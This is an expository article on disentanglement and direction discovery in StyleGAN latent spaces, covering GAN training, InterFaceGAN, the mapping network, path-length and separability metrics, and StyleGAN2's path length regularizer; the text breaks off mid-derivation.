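# Disentanglement and unsupervised direction discovery in StyleGAN latent spaces

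## Generative adversarial networks, latent vectors and disentanglement

StyleGAN is a neural network that produces photorealistic images, best known for portraits of people who do not exist. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), researchers at NVIDIA, presented the first version in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Each portrait starts as a list of 512 random numbers, called the latent code. Although the training photographs had no labels, the space of codes contains directions with a recognizable meaning. For example, adding one fixed vector to the code of almost any face turns the head, and adding another ages the person. Researchers call the space disentangled when such a direction changes one thing and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Unsupervised direction discovery is the search for these directions without human labels.

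### How a GAN turns numbers into images

StyleGAN belongs to the family of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Diffusion models have since displaced GANs in most image generation, though *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) still tries latent editing on newly built ones. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G takes a latent code z, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the pair to counterfeiters and police, each of whom improves under pressure from the other. Formally, the two networks play a game over one quantity:

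min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average over many images or codes. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the quantity and adjusting G to lower it. Early in training, D outputs values so close to 0 for G's crude images that the second term gives G almost no gradient, so in practice G is trained to maximize log D(G(z)) instead. With networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones and D outputs 1/2 for every image. Actual networks are not guaranteed to reach this optimum, and G may collapse, mapping many codes to the same image.

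The usual measure of success is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced by Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, one passes the real images and some 50,000 generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and takes the mean m and covariance matrix C of its internal features for each set. The FID is then ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½). A lower FID means the two sets are more alike, although *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that the score can differ from human judgments, especially for faces.

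The training objective does not refer to pose, age or hair, or to how G should arrange its codes, so any order in the code space is a by-product of training.

### The linear edit, and what "disentangled" means

Nearby codes give similar images, and moving in a straight line from one code to another usually changes the image gradually. A simple way to edit an image is therefore to add a multiple of a unit vector n to its code z, generating G(z + αn) instead of G(z). α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses it.

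Ideally, n controls a single factor of variation, meaning one way in which images differ. *Representation Learning* (2012), an early review, describes an image as the product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and notes that such factors tend to change independently.

If the starting image shows a brown-haired person facing the camera, a small step α along an entangled direction turns the head a little and slightly lightens the hair, and a large step produces a blond person in profile. A disentangled pose direction turns the head just as far but keeps the hair brown, while a different direction lightens the hair without turning the head. Real generators show both behaviours. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) moved StyleGAN codes a long way along a pose direction in Z, the space of random input codes, and the skin colour drifted as the head turned. The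 same edit worked better in W, the space to which a small mapping network maps each code before the image is generated.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, find no agreed definition of disentanglement. The most widely cited definition requires that changing one dimension of the code changes one factor, while a rival definition requires that changing one factor changes only one dimension. Later authors split the idea into separate properties: modularity (each code variable captures at most one factor), compactness (a single variable captures each factor) and explicitness (the code retains all the relevant information about the factors). Modularity matters most for image editing, where having two directions that both turn the head violates compactness but causes no problem.

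GAN researchers mostly use a geometric definition of disentanglement. Karras and colleagues describe the common goal as a latent space made up of linear subspaces that each control one factor. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) calls a perturbation v disentangled at a code z if G(z + v) differs from G(z) in only one factor. This v may vary with z, and the space is globally disentangled only if the same v works for every z. The edit z + αn relies on global disentanglement because it uses the same n for every image.

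Correlated factors complicate disentanglement further. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a code variable that records a banana shape, which also carries information about colour because most bananas are yellow. They therefore require only that the variable add no information about colour once the shape is known, a weaker condition than independence. Similarly, older people in the training photographs of faces wear glasses more often, but a disentangled age direction should not add glasses to a face that had none.

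### Directions from examples and labels

The first directions in latent space came from vector arithmetic. Language researchers had already found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same arithmetic on the latent codes of generated faces. Using one face per concept gave unstable results, but averaging the codes of three faces per concept gave consistent images of the expected kind. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave a blur of overlapping faces. They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and adding it in varying amounts to random codes rotated the heads. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic on a later GAN, where a man with brown, curly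 hair, minus a man with black hair, plus a woman with black hair, gave a woman with brown, curly hair. These demonstrations use chosen examples and do not measure how often the arithmetic fails.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, made the idea more systematic with a method they named InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN, and scored each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses using a network trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring codes, and used 70% of these to fit a linear classifier, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary in code space. The direction n is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, so moving along n is the shortest way across it. If the attribute score is proportional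 to nᵀz, the signed distance from the boundary, a step of size α along n changes the score by the same amount for every face.

The boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of held-out codes with clear-cut scores. Accuracy on the remaining 480,000 faces ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. The same attribute network supplied the labels for fitting and testing, so these figures measure agreement with that network, including its mistakes. The edits worked well near the boundary, but a face moved more than about five units away no longer looked like the same person. This is unsurprising, since a random code lands that far out less than once in a million draws.

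Shen and colleagues also measured entanglement as the cosine of the angle between two directions (0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they coincide). The pose direction was nearly perpendicular to the other directions. The cosine was 0.49 between age and gender and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses, close to the correlations between the same attributes in the generated images (0.42 and 0.47). Making a face older therefore tended to make it male. To correct this, they used projection, subtracting from the age direction n₁ its component along the gender direction n₂, which leaves n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂. Moving along the new vector aged the face while barely changing its gender.

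This repair can only remove entanglement that shows up as an angle between directions, but directions that are perpendicular in latent space can still affect the same attribute in the image. The 2020 version of the study found that almost all the directions in StyleGAN's W space were already perpendicular, so projection had nothing to subtract. Yet an age edit that raised the predicted age score by 0.54 also raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20, because the age direction itself included glasses.

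### Why labels limit what can be found

A supervised method needs an attribute classifier for every direction, and classifiers exist for few attributes. *Everything is There in Latent Space* (2022) argues that this dependence limits editing to a small set of attributes. Researchers can label more attributes by hand, as Shen, Gu and colleagues did when they marked 4,000 defective images and obtained a direction that repaired visual glitches, but they have to think of each attribute first. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, mainly object that such methods find only directions "which researchers expect to identify". Some methods replace the human labels with transformations that a computer can apply by itself, such as zooming or shifting the picture, but they find only directions that produce those transformations.

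Labels don't remove bias either. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) points out that randomly sampled latent codes reproduce the correlations in the generator's training set, and a classifier fitted to them passes those correlations on to the direction. The paper proposes balancing the sample across attributes before fitting, which again requires knowing the attributes.

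A random latent direction typically alters several factors at once, as Voynov and Babenko show on handwritten digits, so a search without labels needs some other criterion for choosing directions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such a search also requires assumptions about the model and the data.

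### Three tools on a two-number generator

The usual criteria come from linear algebra, and a toy generator is enough to explain them. Its code has two numbers, and we record only two things about its output:

| Effect on the image | First code number up by 1 | Second code number up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Head angle (degrees) | +6 | +8 |
| Hair lightness (points) | −4 | +3 |

The four numbers form the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each code number. For a small step, G(z + αn) is approximately G(z) + αJn. The rates are constant in the toy example but vary with z in a real generator, where the matrix is also much larger. For a StyleGAN face, it has about 3.1 million rows, one per pixel value, and 512 columns, one per code number.

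Both code numbers are entangled here because each affects both head and hair. Singular value decomposition finds better directions. It factors the matrix as J = USVᵀ. The columns of V (the right singular vectors) are perpendicular directions in code space, and the columns of U (the left singular vectors) are the perpendicular output changes they cause. S holds the singular values, the factors by which J stretches each direction. In the toy example, the first right singular vector is (0.6, 0.8). A unit step along it turns the head by 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 degrees and changes the hair by −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0 points. A unit step along the second, (−0.8, 0.6), leaves the head still and lightens the hair by 5 points. The singular values are therefore 10 and 5, and no unit step in any direction moves the output by more than 10. *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018)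 proposes the right singular vectors of a GAN's Jacobian as candidate factors because they produce the largest instantaneous changes and those changes are perpendicular to one another. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) explains that this is feasible even when J is large, because an iterative procedure can extract the leading vectors without writing out the matrix.

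Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of points, rather than a matrix of rates, and finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, in order of variance. Suppose we draw many toy codes whose two numbers are independent and each have variance 1. PCA on the codes finds no dominant direction, because the variance is the same in every direction. PCA on the outputs finds a variance of 100 along head angle and 25 along hair lightness, with no correlation between them. These variances are the squares of the singular values, and head angle accounts for 80% of the total.

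The toy example separates pose from hair color because of the numbers in its table. If the top row were +2 and +1 and the bottom row +1 and +2, the leading singular vector would have equal parts of both code numbers, and a step along it would turn the head and lighten the hair together. A pure pose direction, (2, −1), and a pure hair direction, (−1, 2), would still exist, but they are not perpendicular, so a method that returns only perpendicular directions could not find both. Similar mixing seems to happen in practice. Voynov and Babenko, who were proposing a competing method, report that moving along the singular vectors of a real GAN's Jacobian often has a recognizable effect but typically changes lighting and geometry at the same time.

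## The mapping network and the evidence that it untangles the latent space

In earlier GANs, the latent code enters the generator only at the first layer, and each later layer works on the output of the one before. Karras and colleagues instead put a small network, called the mapping network, in front of the generator to turn the random code z into a second code w, and they fed w to every layer. The mapping network's outputs make up the space W.

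### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN first draws 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and normalizes the resulting vector z. The mapping network f then passes z through eight fully connected layers. Each layer computes 512 weighted sums of its 512 inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output, w = f(z), also has 512 numbers. The mapping network can therefore only rearrange the information in z or discard part of it. It trains together with the rest of the generator on the ordinary adversarial objective, but at a learning rate 100 times lower, because deep mapping networks tended to make training unstable at high rates.

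The rest of the generator, the synthesis network g, produces the image. It has 18 convolutional layers, two at each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. A convolution computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of its input, and its output has many channels, each a grid of numbers that shows where one learned visual pattern is present. The first layer's input is a learned constant, a 4 × 4 grid with 512 channels that is identical for every image, whereas a traditional generator uses the latent code there. Karras and colleagues at first kept the traditional input as well, but removing it barely changed the FID, from 4.85 to 4.88, on FFHQ, the set of 70,000 portraits they collected for the paper.

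The code w acts on the image through styles instead. For each layer, a learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns w into a style, which consists of a scale y_s and an offset y_b for every channel. An operation named adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) then applies the style after the convolution:

AdaIN(xᵢ, y) = y_s,i · (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + y_b,i

Here xᵢ is the i-th channel, and μ(xᵢ) and σ(xᵢ) are its mean and standard deviation over all positions in the image. Suppose a channel has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the style gives it a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.5. A value of 7 in the channel first becomes (7 − 3)/2 = 2 and then 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. The same scale and offset apply at every position, so a style can strengthen or weaken a pattern across the whole picture but cannot place it in one spot. Styles are therefore suited to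 controlling properties of the whole image, such as pose and lighting.

After each convolution, the generator adds a fresh grid of random noise, multiplied by a learned factor for each channel, to produce fine random detail. With w fixed, new noise rearranges individual hairs and parts of the background without changing identity or pose. A generator without noise inputs has to derive all such detail from the latent code, which strongly affects the measurements below.

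### Why each style governs one convolution

AdaIN removes the scale of each channel it receives. If the style at one layer doubles every channel entering the next convolution, the convolution's outputs and their standard deviations roughly double, and the next AdaIN cancels the doubling when it divides by those standard deviations. Doubling a single channel does have an effect, because the convolution then gives that feature more weight relative to the others, and the resulting pattern carries into later layers. But the strength of each channel after the next AdaIN depends only on the next style, so each style controls one convolution before another style overrides it.

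This makes style mixing possible, in which some layers receive styles from one code and the rest from another. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles for the coarsest layers (4 × 4 and 8 × 8) from face B to face A, the result had B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses but A's colours and finer features. Copying the middle layers (16 × 16 and 32 × 32) transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Copying the fine layers mostly transferred the colour scheme. The layers thus separate some factors by scale, however W is arranged, and an editor can apply a direction to only a few layers.

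Karras and colleagues encouraged this separation by generating up to 90% of the images during training from two codes, switching between them at a random layer. They call this mixing regularization. When they mixed two codes at test time, the FID was 8.22 for a generator trained without it and 5.11 for one trained with it. Mixing regularization may not be essential, however, because Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) switched it off in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, which introduced StyleGAN3, and found that styles still mixed quite reliably.

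Only the first version of StyleGAN used AdaIN. Because AdaIN normalizes every channel separately, it can destroy the information in the channels' relative strengths. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs resembling water droplets in most StyleGAN images to this normalization. They suggest that the generator learned to produce the blobs as a workaround. An extreme spike in one place dominates the channel's mean and standard deviation, so the generator can set the signal's strength freely everywhere else. Removing the normalization eliminated the blobs but also the separate control of coarse and fine features, because a style can amplify a channel tenfold or more, and later layers cannot process the result properly unless that amplification is cancelled.

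StyleGAN2 cancels the expected amplification instead of the measured one. A style there has only scales sᵢ, which multiply the convolution's weights θ, and a second step ("demodulation") rescales the weights for each output channel:

θ′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · θᵢⱼₖ, θ″ᵢⱼₖ = θ′ᵢⱼₖ / √(Σᵢ,ₖ θ′ᵢⱼₖ² + ε)

The index i runs over input channels, j over output channels and k over positions in the convolution's window, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the inputs are independent with standard deviation 1, the outputs also have standard deviation 1, whatever the style. This change removes the droplets, and style mixing still works.

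### The density argument

Karras and colleagues justify the mapping network with an argument about probability. Codes in Z follow a distribution fixed before training, and a well-trained generator produces each kind of image as often as it occurs in the training data. Each kind of image must therefore take up a share of Z equal to its share of the data, and a kind that never occurs must take up none.

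Suppose faces differ in only two factors, masculinity m and hair length h, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The training set covers all combinations evenly, except that it has no long-haired men (m and h both above 1/2). For simplicity, let z consist of two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the generator were perfectly disentangled, with z₁ setting m and z₂ setting h, a quarter of all codes would have both numbers above 1/2 and produce long-haired men, which the discriminator would learn to reject. Stretching or squeezing either axis changes that share but cannot reduce it to zero as long as the generator still produces some men and some long hair.

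The generator has to warp the mapping from codes to factors. It can reproduce the data exactly by using z₁ to set m and z₂ to set h within the range of hair lengths that exists for that m, so that h = z₂ when m is below 1/2 and h = z₂/2 when m is above it. Two thirds of the training faces have m below 1/2, so m passes 1/2 when z₁ passes 2/3. The code (0.5, 0.8) then gives a face with m = 0.375 and h = 0.8. Raising z₁ alone to 0.8 gives m = 0.7 and h = 0.4, so the face becomes more masculine and its hair becomes half as long.

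W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can send each z to the point w = (m, h). The codes then fill an L-shaped region with one empty corner, and the synthesis network can take masculinity from w₁ and hair length from w₂. The bend is now inside the mapping network, before any edit to w. Raising w₁ from 0.375 to 0.7 while keeping w₂ at 0.8 gives a code for a long-haired man. The mapping network never outputs that code, so training never tested the image that the synthesis network generates from it.

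Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. Karras and colleagues argue that Z must match the density of the data and that this rules out full disentanglement for typical datasets. In the two-factor example, this conclusion follows from the independence of z₁ and z₂. The architecture leaves W free of a fixed distribution, but the training objective does not require the mapping network to use that freedom to untangle the factors of variation. Karras and colleagues only posit that training encourages this, reasoning that realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code.

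The argument also doesn't apply to factors that are merely correlated in the way two Gaussian variables can be. A Gaussian Z can represent such factors exactly with two directions that are not perpendicular, and a straight direction still changes one factor and leaves the other alone. Z has to curve only when some combinations of factors are missing, or when the factors depend on each other in some other way that a Gaussian cannot reproduce.

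The uneven density of W has a practical use, called truncation. Rare kinds of image give the generator little to learn from, and their quality suffers. Averaging f(z) over many random z gives the centre of W, written w̄, and truncation pulls a code towards it:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ < 1

At ψ = 0, every latent code gives the same average face. A negative ψ gives an "anti-face", in which the viewpoint, glasses, age, hair length and often the gender flip. Values between 0 and 1 improve image quality but reduce variety. The code NVIDIA released with the paper uses ψ = 0.7 by default and applies it only to the first eight layers, so fine detail keeps its full variety. Karras and colleagues computed their FID figures without truncation.

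### Two metrics that need no known factors

The disentanglement metrics available in 2018 required an encoder, a network that converts images back into latent codes. The baseline, a traditional GAN, had no encoder, so Karras and colleagues devised two new metrics.

Perceptual path length (PPL) measures how quickly the image changes as the code moves from one random point to another. In Z and in W it is

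l_Z = E[ (1/ε²) · d( G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε)) ) ]

l_W = E[ (1/ε²) · d( g(lerp(f(z₁), f(z₂); t)), g(lerp(f(z₁), f(z₂); t + ε)) ) ]

Here z₁ and z₂ are two random codes, t is a random position between 0 and 1 on the path between them, and ε is a step of 0.0001. In W the path is a straight line (lerp). In Z, where the codes are normalized, it follows the surface of a sphere (slerp). The distance d measures how different two images are using the internal features of VGG16, an image classifier, with the features weighted to fit human judgments of similarity. E is an average over 100,000 samples, and the images are cropped to the face.

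Since d grows with the square of the difference between images, PPL is an average squared speed. If two images lie 10 units apart and the picture changes steadily along the path between them, the speed is always 10 and the average squared speed is 100. If the whole change happens within a tenth of the path, the speed there is 100, the squared speed is 10,000 and the average over the path is 1,000. Detours also raise PPL, for example when glasses appear halfway between two faces that have none.

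Linear separability asks whether a flat boundary in code space can divide images by attribute. Karras and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 attributes on CelebA-HQ, a labelled set of celebrity portraits, and applied them to 200,000 generated images. For each attribute they discarded the half on which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the code. The score combines what remains uncertain:

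separability = exp( Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) )

Xᵢ is the side of the boundary on which a code falls, Yᵢ is the classifier's label for attribute i, and the conditional entropy H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once the side is known. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 1.

Both metrics measure straightness more than disentanglement. If we multiplied the vectors in W by any invertible matrix and applied its inverse at the input to the synthesis network, straight lines would stay straight and flat boundaries would stay flat, so PPL would not change and separability would hardly change, even though the coordinates had been mixed. A space can therefore score well on both metrics even if the direction that changes age also adds glasses.

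### What the 2018 measurements show

Karras and colleagues measured a traditional generator in Z and several style-based ones in W, all trained on FFHQ. Lower values are better in every column.

| Generator | Space | PPL, full path | PPL, endpoints | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Style-based, without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| With noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
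| With noise, and mixing in 50% of training images | W | 231.5 | 182.1 | 3.51 |
| With noise, and mixing in 90% of training images | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The main result is that separability falls from 10.78 to 3.79. The score is the exponential of a sum of 40 entropies, which exaggerates the change somewhat. The sum itself falls by 44%, from 2.38 to 1.33. This improvement does not depend on the noise inputs, since the generator scores 3.61 without them.

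Without noise inputs, the full path length in W is greater than in the traditional generator's Z (446.2 against 412.0), so the mapping network and styles did not make interpolation smoother by this measure. Adding noise then cut the path length by 55%, probably because w no longer had to encode the position of every hair, so a small step in w no longer rearranged such detail. Feng, Zhao and Zha (2020), in *Understanding Noise Injection in GANs*, offer a theory that fits this. A generator with 512 inputs can vary its images in at most 512 independent ways around any given image, whereas hair, freckles and wrinkles vary in many more. Feng et al. prove that a generator without noise and with too few independent variations must either change arbitrarily fast somewhere or fail to capture the data distribution. Noise supplies the missing variation, so the dependence on the code can stay smooth.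 On this account, much of the drop in path length reflects the removal of fine detail from W. This helps with editing but does not show that pose and age have been separated.

Mixing regularization made paths longer again, from 200.5 to 234.0. Karras and colleagues suggest that mixing makes it harder for W to encode factors that span several scales, because the generator has to handle coarse and fine styles that come from different faces.

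Their other comparison varies the depth of the mapping network.

| Generator | Mapping layers | Space | Separability | PPL, full path | PPL, endpoints | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0 | Z | 10.78 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 5.25 |
| Traditional | 8 | Z | 170.29 | 896.2 | 902.0 | 4.87 |
| Traditional | 8 | W | 6.52 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 4.87 |
| Style-based | 0 | Z | 9.88 | 283.5 | 285.5 | 5.06 |
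| Style-based | 1 | W | 6.81 | 219.9 | 209.4 | 4.60 |
| Style-based | 2 | W | 6.25 | 217.8 | 199.9 | 4.43 |
| Style-based | 8 | W | 3.79 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 4.40 |

The traditional generator gives the cleanest test of the mapping network, because nothing else about it changes when the network is added. With eight mapping layers, separability is 6.52 in W, compared with 10.78 in the original generator's Z (lower is better), and the full path is 21% shorter. FID also improves. Separability in Z, however, worsens from 10.78 to 170.29. With a mapping network, Z no longer has to be simple, and the curvature is concentrated in the mapping from Z to W.

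Comparing Z and W within a single StyleGAN exaggerates the benefit of the mapping network, because the network makes Z worse as well as making W better. For its released face generator, NVIDIA reports a separability of 165.0 in Z and 3.74 in W, and a full path length of 664.9 in Z and 233.3 in W. The fairer baseline is a style-based generator with no mapping network, which has a separability of 9.88 and a full path length of 283.5. With an eight-layer mapping network, these fall to 3.79 and 234.0, a reduction of 42% in the summed entropies and 17% in the full path length.

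Separability improves from 6.81 with one mapping layer to 3.79 with eight, but full path length increases slightly, from 219.9 to 234.0. The tables give no spread between training runs, so the increase in path length may be due to chance. NVIDIA's figures for the released generator differ from the published ones by only about 1%, which suggests that the measurement is stable but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

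The endpoint column helps explain the discrepancy. Full-path sampling uses any t between 0 and 1, whereas endpoint sampling uses only t = 0 or t = 1, where the code is one that the mapping network produced. In the two-factor example, the straight line from a long-haired woman at (0.2, 0.9) to a short-haired man at (0.9, 0.2) passes through (0.55, 0.55), in the empty corner. The generator was not trained there and may draw something odd. Karras and colleagues therefore regard the full-path measure as slightly biased against W. Endpoint sampling gives a lower figure in W and nearly the same figure in Z.

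Path length measured at the endpoints falls steadily as the mapping network gets deeper, from 209.4 to 199.9 to 195.9. The gap between this measure and the full-path measure also widens, from 5% of the full path length with one mapping layer to 16% with eight. A deeper mapping network may therefore make W straighter where there are codes but leave more empty regions between them. Endpoint sampling tests the density argument better, but the full path is at least as relevant to editing, because adding αn to a code can also move it into an empty region.

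PPL also reflects image quality. In 2019 Karras and colleagues scored individual images of cats by the path length around their codes and found that low-scoring images were mostly coherent and high-scoring ones were often broken. They suggest that training enlarges the regions of latent space that yield good images and squeezes the bad ones into small regions where the picture changes fast. A lower PPL can therefore mean fewer broken images rather than better separated factors. They also changed the metric by no longer cropping images to the face and by sampling only the path endpoints. The first StyleGAN scores 212.1 on this version, and that is the score to compare with later papers' figures.

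### Tests by other researchers

Shen and colleagues fitted their attribute boundaries in both Z and W of a StyleGAN. On faces with clear-cut attributes both sets of boundaries worked well, but over all faces those in W were much more accurate. This comparison has the same problem as NVIDIA's, because the mapping network may have made Z more entangled. They also compared W with the Z of PGGAN, which has no mapping network, and the boundaries in W were again more accurate. The two generators differ in other ways too, so the result supports the style-based design as a whole.

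A test without attribute classifiers comes from *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, which examined every layer of the mapping network. At a given code, the leading left singular vectors of the Jacobian from z to a layer are the main directions in which that layer's output can move. The paper's Distortion score compares these sets of directions at different codes:

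Distortion = I_rand / I_local

I_rand is the average angle between the sets at two random codes, and I_local is the average angle between those at two neighbouring codes. A low ratio means that similar directions are available everywhere, which is necessary for a fixed editing direction to work. In every StyleGAN tested, Distortion was lowest in layers 7 and 8 (layer 8 is W itself). The number of substantial directions also fell with depth. In the W of a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the 150th singular value was about 0.5% of the first, so most of the 512 dimensions hardly matter around any one face.

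These results are consistent with the claim that the mapping network straightens the latent space, but they do not show that W is the best place to edit. When the researchers moved codes along two fixed directions at once, visible artefacts appeared at the extremes in layer 3 and W but not in layer 7.

How much the straightness matters depends on the editing method. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) edited iris images by recalculating the direction at each step from the gradient towards a target attribute. Its edits could therefore follow a curved path, whereas the edit w + αn moves in a straight line. Editing in Z and in W gave no significant difference in image quality or identity preservation, though edits in W reached the target faster.

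*StyleGenes* (2023) frees the latent space from a fixed distribution without a mapping network. It uses a learned collection of discrete codes, which can move during training and so change their density. Attributes were considerably easier to predict from these codes than from those of a StyleGAN with a mapping network, which the paper takes as a sign of better disentanglement. This supports the density argument but weakens the case for the eight-layer network in particular. Other researchers search the styles computed from W instead of W itself. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), for example, looks for controls in single style channels.

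Good image quality no longer requires the mapping network. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, removed it from StyleGAN2 along with the styles, the noise inputs and most of the other special features. This raised the FID on small FFHQ images from 7.52 to 12.46, but a more stable training objective and a modern convolutional architecture then brought it down to 7.05, better than the original. They warn that the new model is unsuited to image editing because it lacks components for disentangled synthesis, though they infer this from its design rather than from measurements of its latent space. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* kept a small mapping network, a vector w and a scale for each channel, although almost everything else about its generator differs from StyleGAN.

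In their 2018 experiments, Karras and colleagues tracked FID and path length over 25 million training images. After the generator reached full resolution, FID kept falling slowly while path length slowly rose, in both the traditional generator and StyleGAN. They concluded that the later gains in image quality came with a more entangled representation, and asked whether training could keep paths short without this trade-off. StyleGAN2 attempts this with a penalty derived from the path length metric.

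## The path length regularizer

StyleGAN2's training loss includes a path length regularizer, which penalizes the generator when equal steps in W change the image by unequal amounts. Karras and colleagues added it in 2019 after noticing that generators with a low perceptual path length (PPL) produced better-formed objects. Unlike PPL, the regularizer measures change in raw pixel values rather than in the features of a vision network, and it favors a uniform amount of change per step rather than a small one.

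### PPL and image quality

Karras and colleagues compared two generators trained on photographs of cats. Both had an FID of 8.53, and their precision (the share of generated images that resemble training images) and recall (the share of training images that the generator can produce) were nearly equal. Their PPLs were 924 and 387, and the generator with the lower PPL produced cat-shaped objects more often. Two car generators, both with an FID of 3.27, showed the same pattern, with PPLs of 1,485 and 437. FID, precision and recall all depend on image classifiers, which respond more to texture than to shape. Karras and colleagues think this is why the three scores did not reflect the difference.

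The evidence is a set of unselected sample images, which no outside judges rated. In both pairs, the generator with the higher PPL was the first StyleGAN and the other was an early snapshot of StyleGAN2, and the two differ in much more than smoothness. The comparison therefore shows that PPL tracks a kind of quality that FID misses, but it does not establish the cause. Karras and colleagues suspect that squeezing bad images into small regions creates distortions that build up and hamper later training. If so, a smoother mapping should give better final images.

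The regularizer compares the amount of change in the image with a target above zero, because a generator could reach a PPL of zero by outputting the same image for every code.

### The loss and how training computes it

Let J be the Jacobian of the synthesis network g at a code w. The loss is

E[ (‖Jᵀy‖ − a)² ]

Here w is a random code from the mapping network, y is a random image whose pixel values are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and a is the target length. The vector Jᵀy has 512 entries, one for each coordinate of w. Each entry is the rate at which g(w)·y, the dot product of the generated image and y, changes with that coordinate.

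In the toy generator from the introduction, the Jacobian J has rows (6, 8) for head angle and (−4, 3) for hair lightness. If y = (1, 0), a pure change of head angle, then Jᵀy = (6, 8), which has length 10. If y = (0, 1), a pure change of hair lightness, then Jᵀy = (−4, 3), which has length 5. The target length can't equal both 10 and 5, so the loss stays above zero.

The Jacobian of a 1024 × 1024 generator has about 1.6 billion entries, too many to write out at every training step. Karras and colleagues avoid this with the identity

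Jᵀy = ∇_w ( g(w)·y )

The overlap g(w)·y is a single number, so backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to all 512 inputs in one backward pass. StyleGAN2 averages the penalty over the layers to make it work with mixing regularization.

The target a starts at zero and follows a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖, keeping 99% of its old value at each update. When Karras and colleagues fixed a in advance, results were less consistent between training runs and datasets, which they attribute to the network changing the overall scale of its weights during the critical early steps. A moving target puts little pressure on the generator to shrink its response to every change in w. The path length penalty would still fall to zero if the generator collapsed and its output no longer depended on w, because J would be zero and the running average would fall to zero with it. StyleGAN2 relies on the adversarial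 loss to keep its images varied.

The regularizer takes a lot of computation because training must differentiate the gradient Jᵀy a second time, with respect to the generator's weights. StyleGAN2 therefore evaluates it only once every eight batches and multiplies it by eight to compensate, which Karras and colleagues call lazy regularization. They first tried this on the discriminator's penalty, where evaluating it once every 16 batches barely changed the FID on faces (from 4.39 to 4.38).

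### Why equal singular values minimize the loss

The proof starts from the singular value decomposition J = USVᵀ, which gives Jᵀy = VSUᵀy. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, so x = Uᵀy consists of 512 independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying by V only rotates the result and leaves its length alone. ‖Jᵀy‖ therefore has the same distribution as

‖Sx‖ = √(s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + … + s₅₁₂²x₅₁₂²)

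where s₁ to s₅₁₂ are the singular values of J. The loss at w depends on them and on nothing else about J.

A random normal vector x in 512 dimensions has a length of about √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so x lies close to a sphere. If every singular value equals a/√512, then ‖Sx‖ is close to a whichever way x points. If the singular values differ, S stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and ‖Sx‖ is greater than a in some directions and less than a in others. Equal singular values therefore minimize the loss.

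Karras and colleagues' version of this argument is an approximation that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. A shorter argument avoids the approximation. Expanding the square gives

E[ (‖Sx‖ − a)² ] = Σsᵢ² − 2a·E‖Sx‖ + a²

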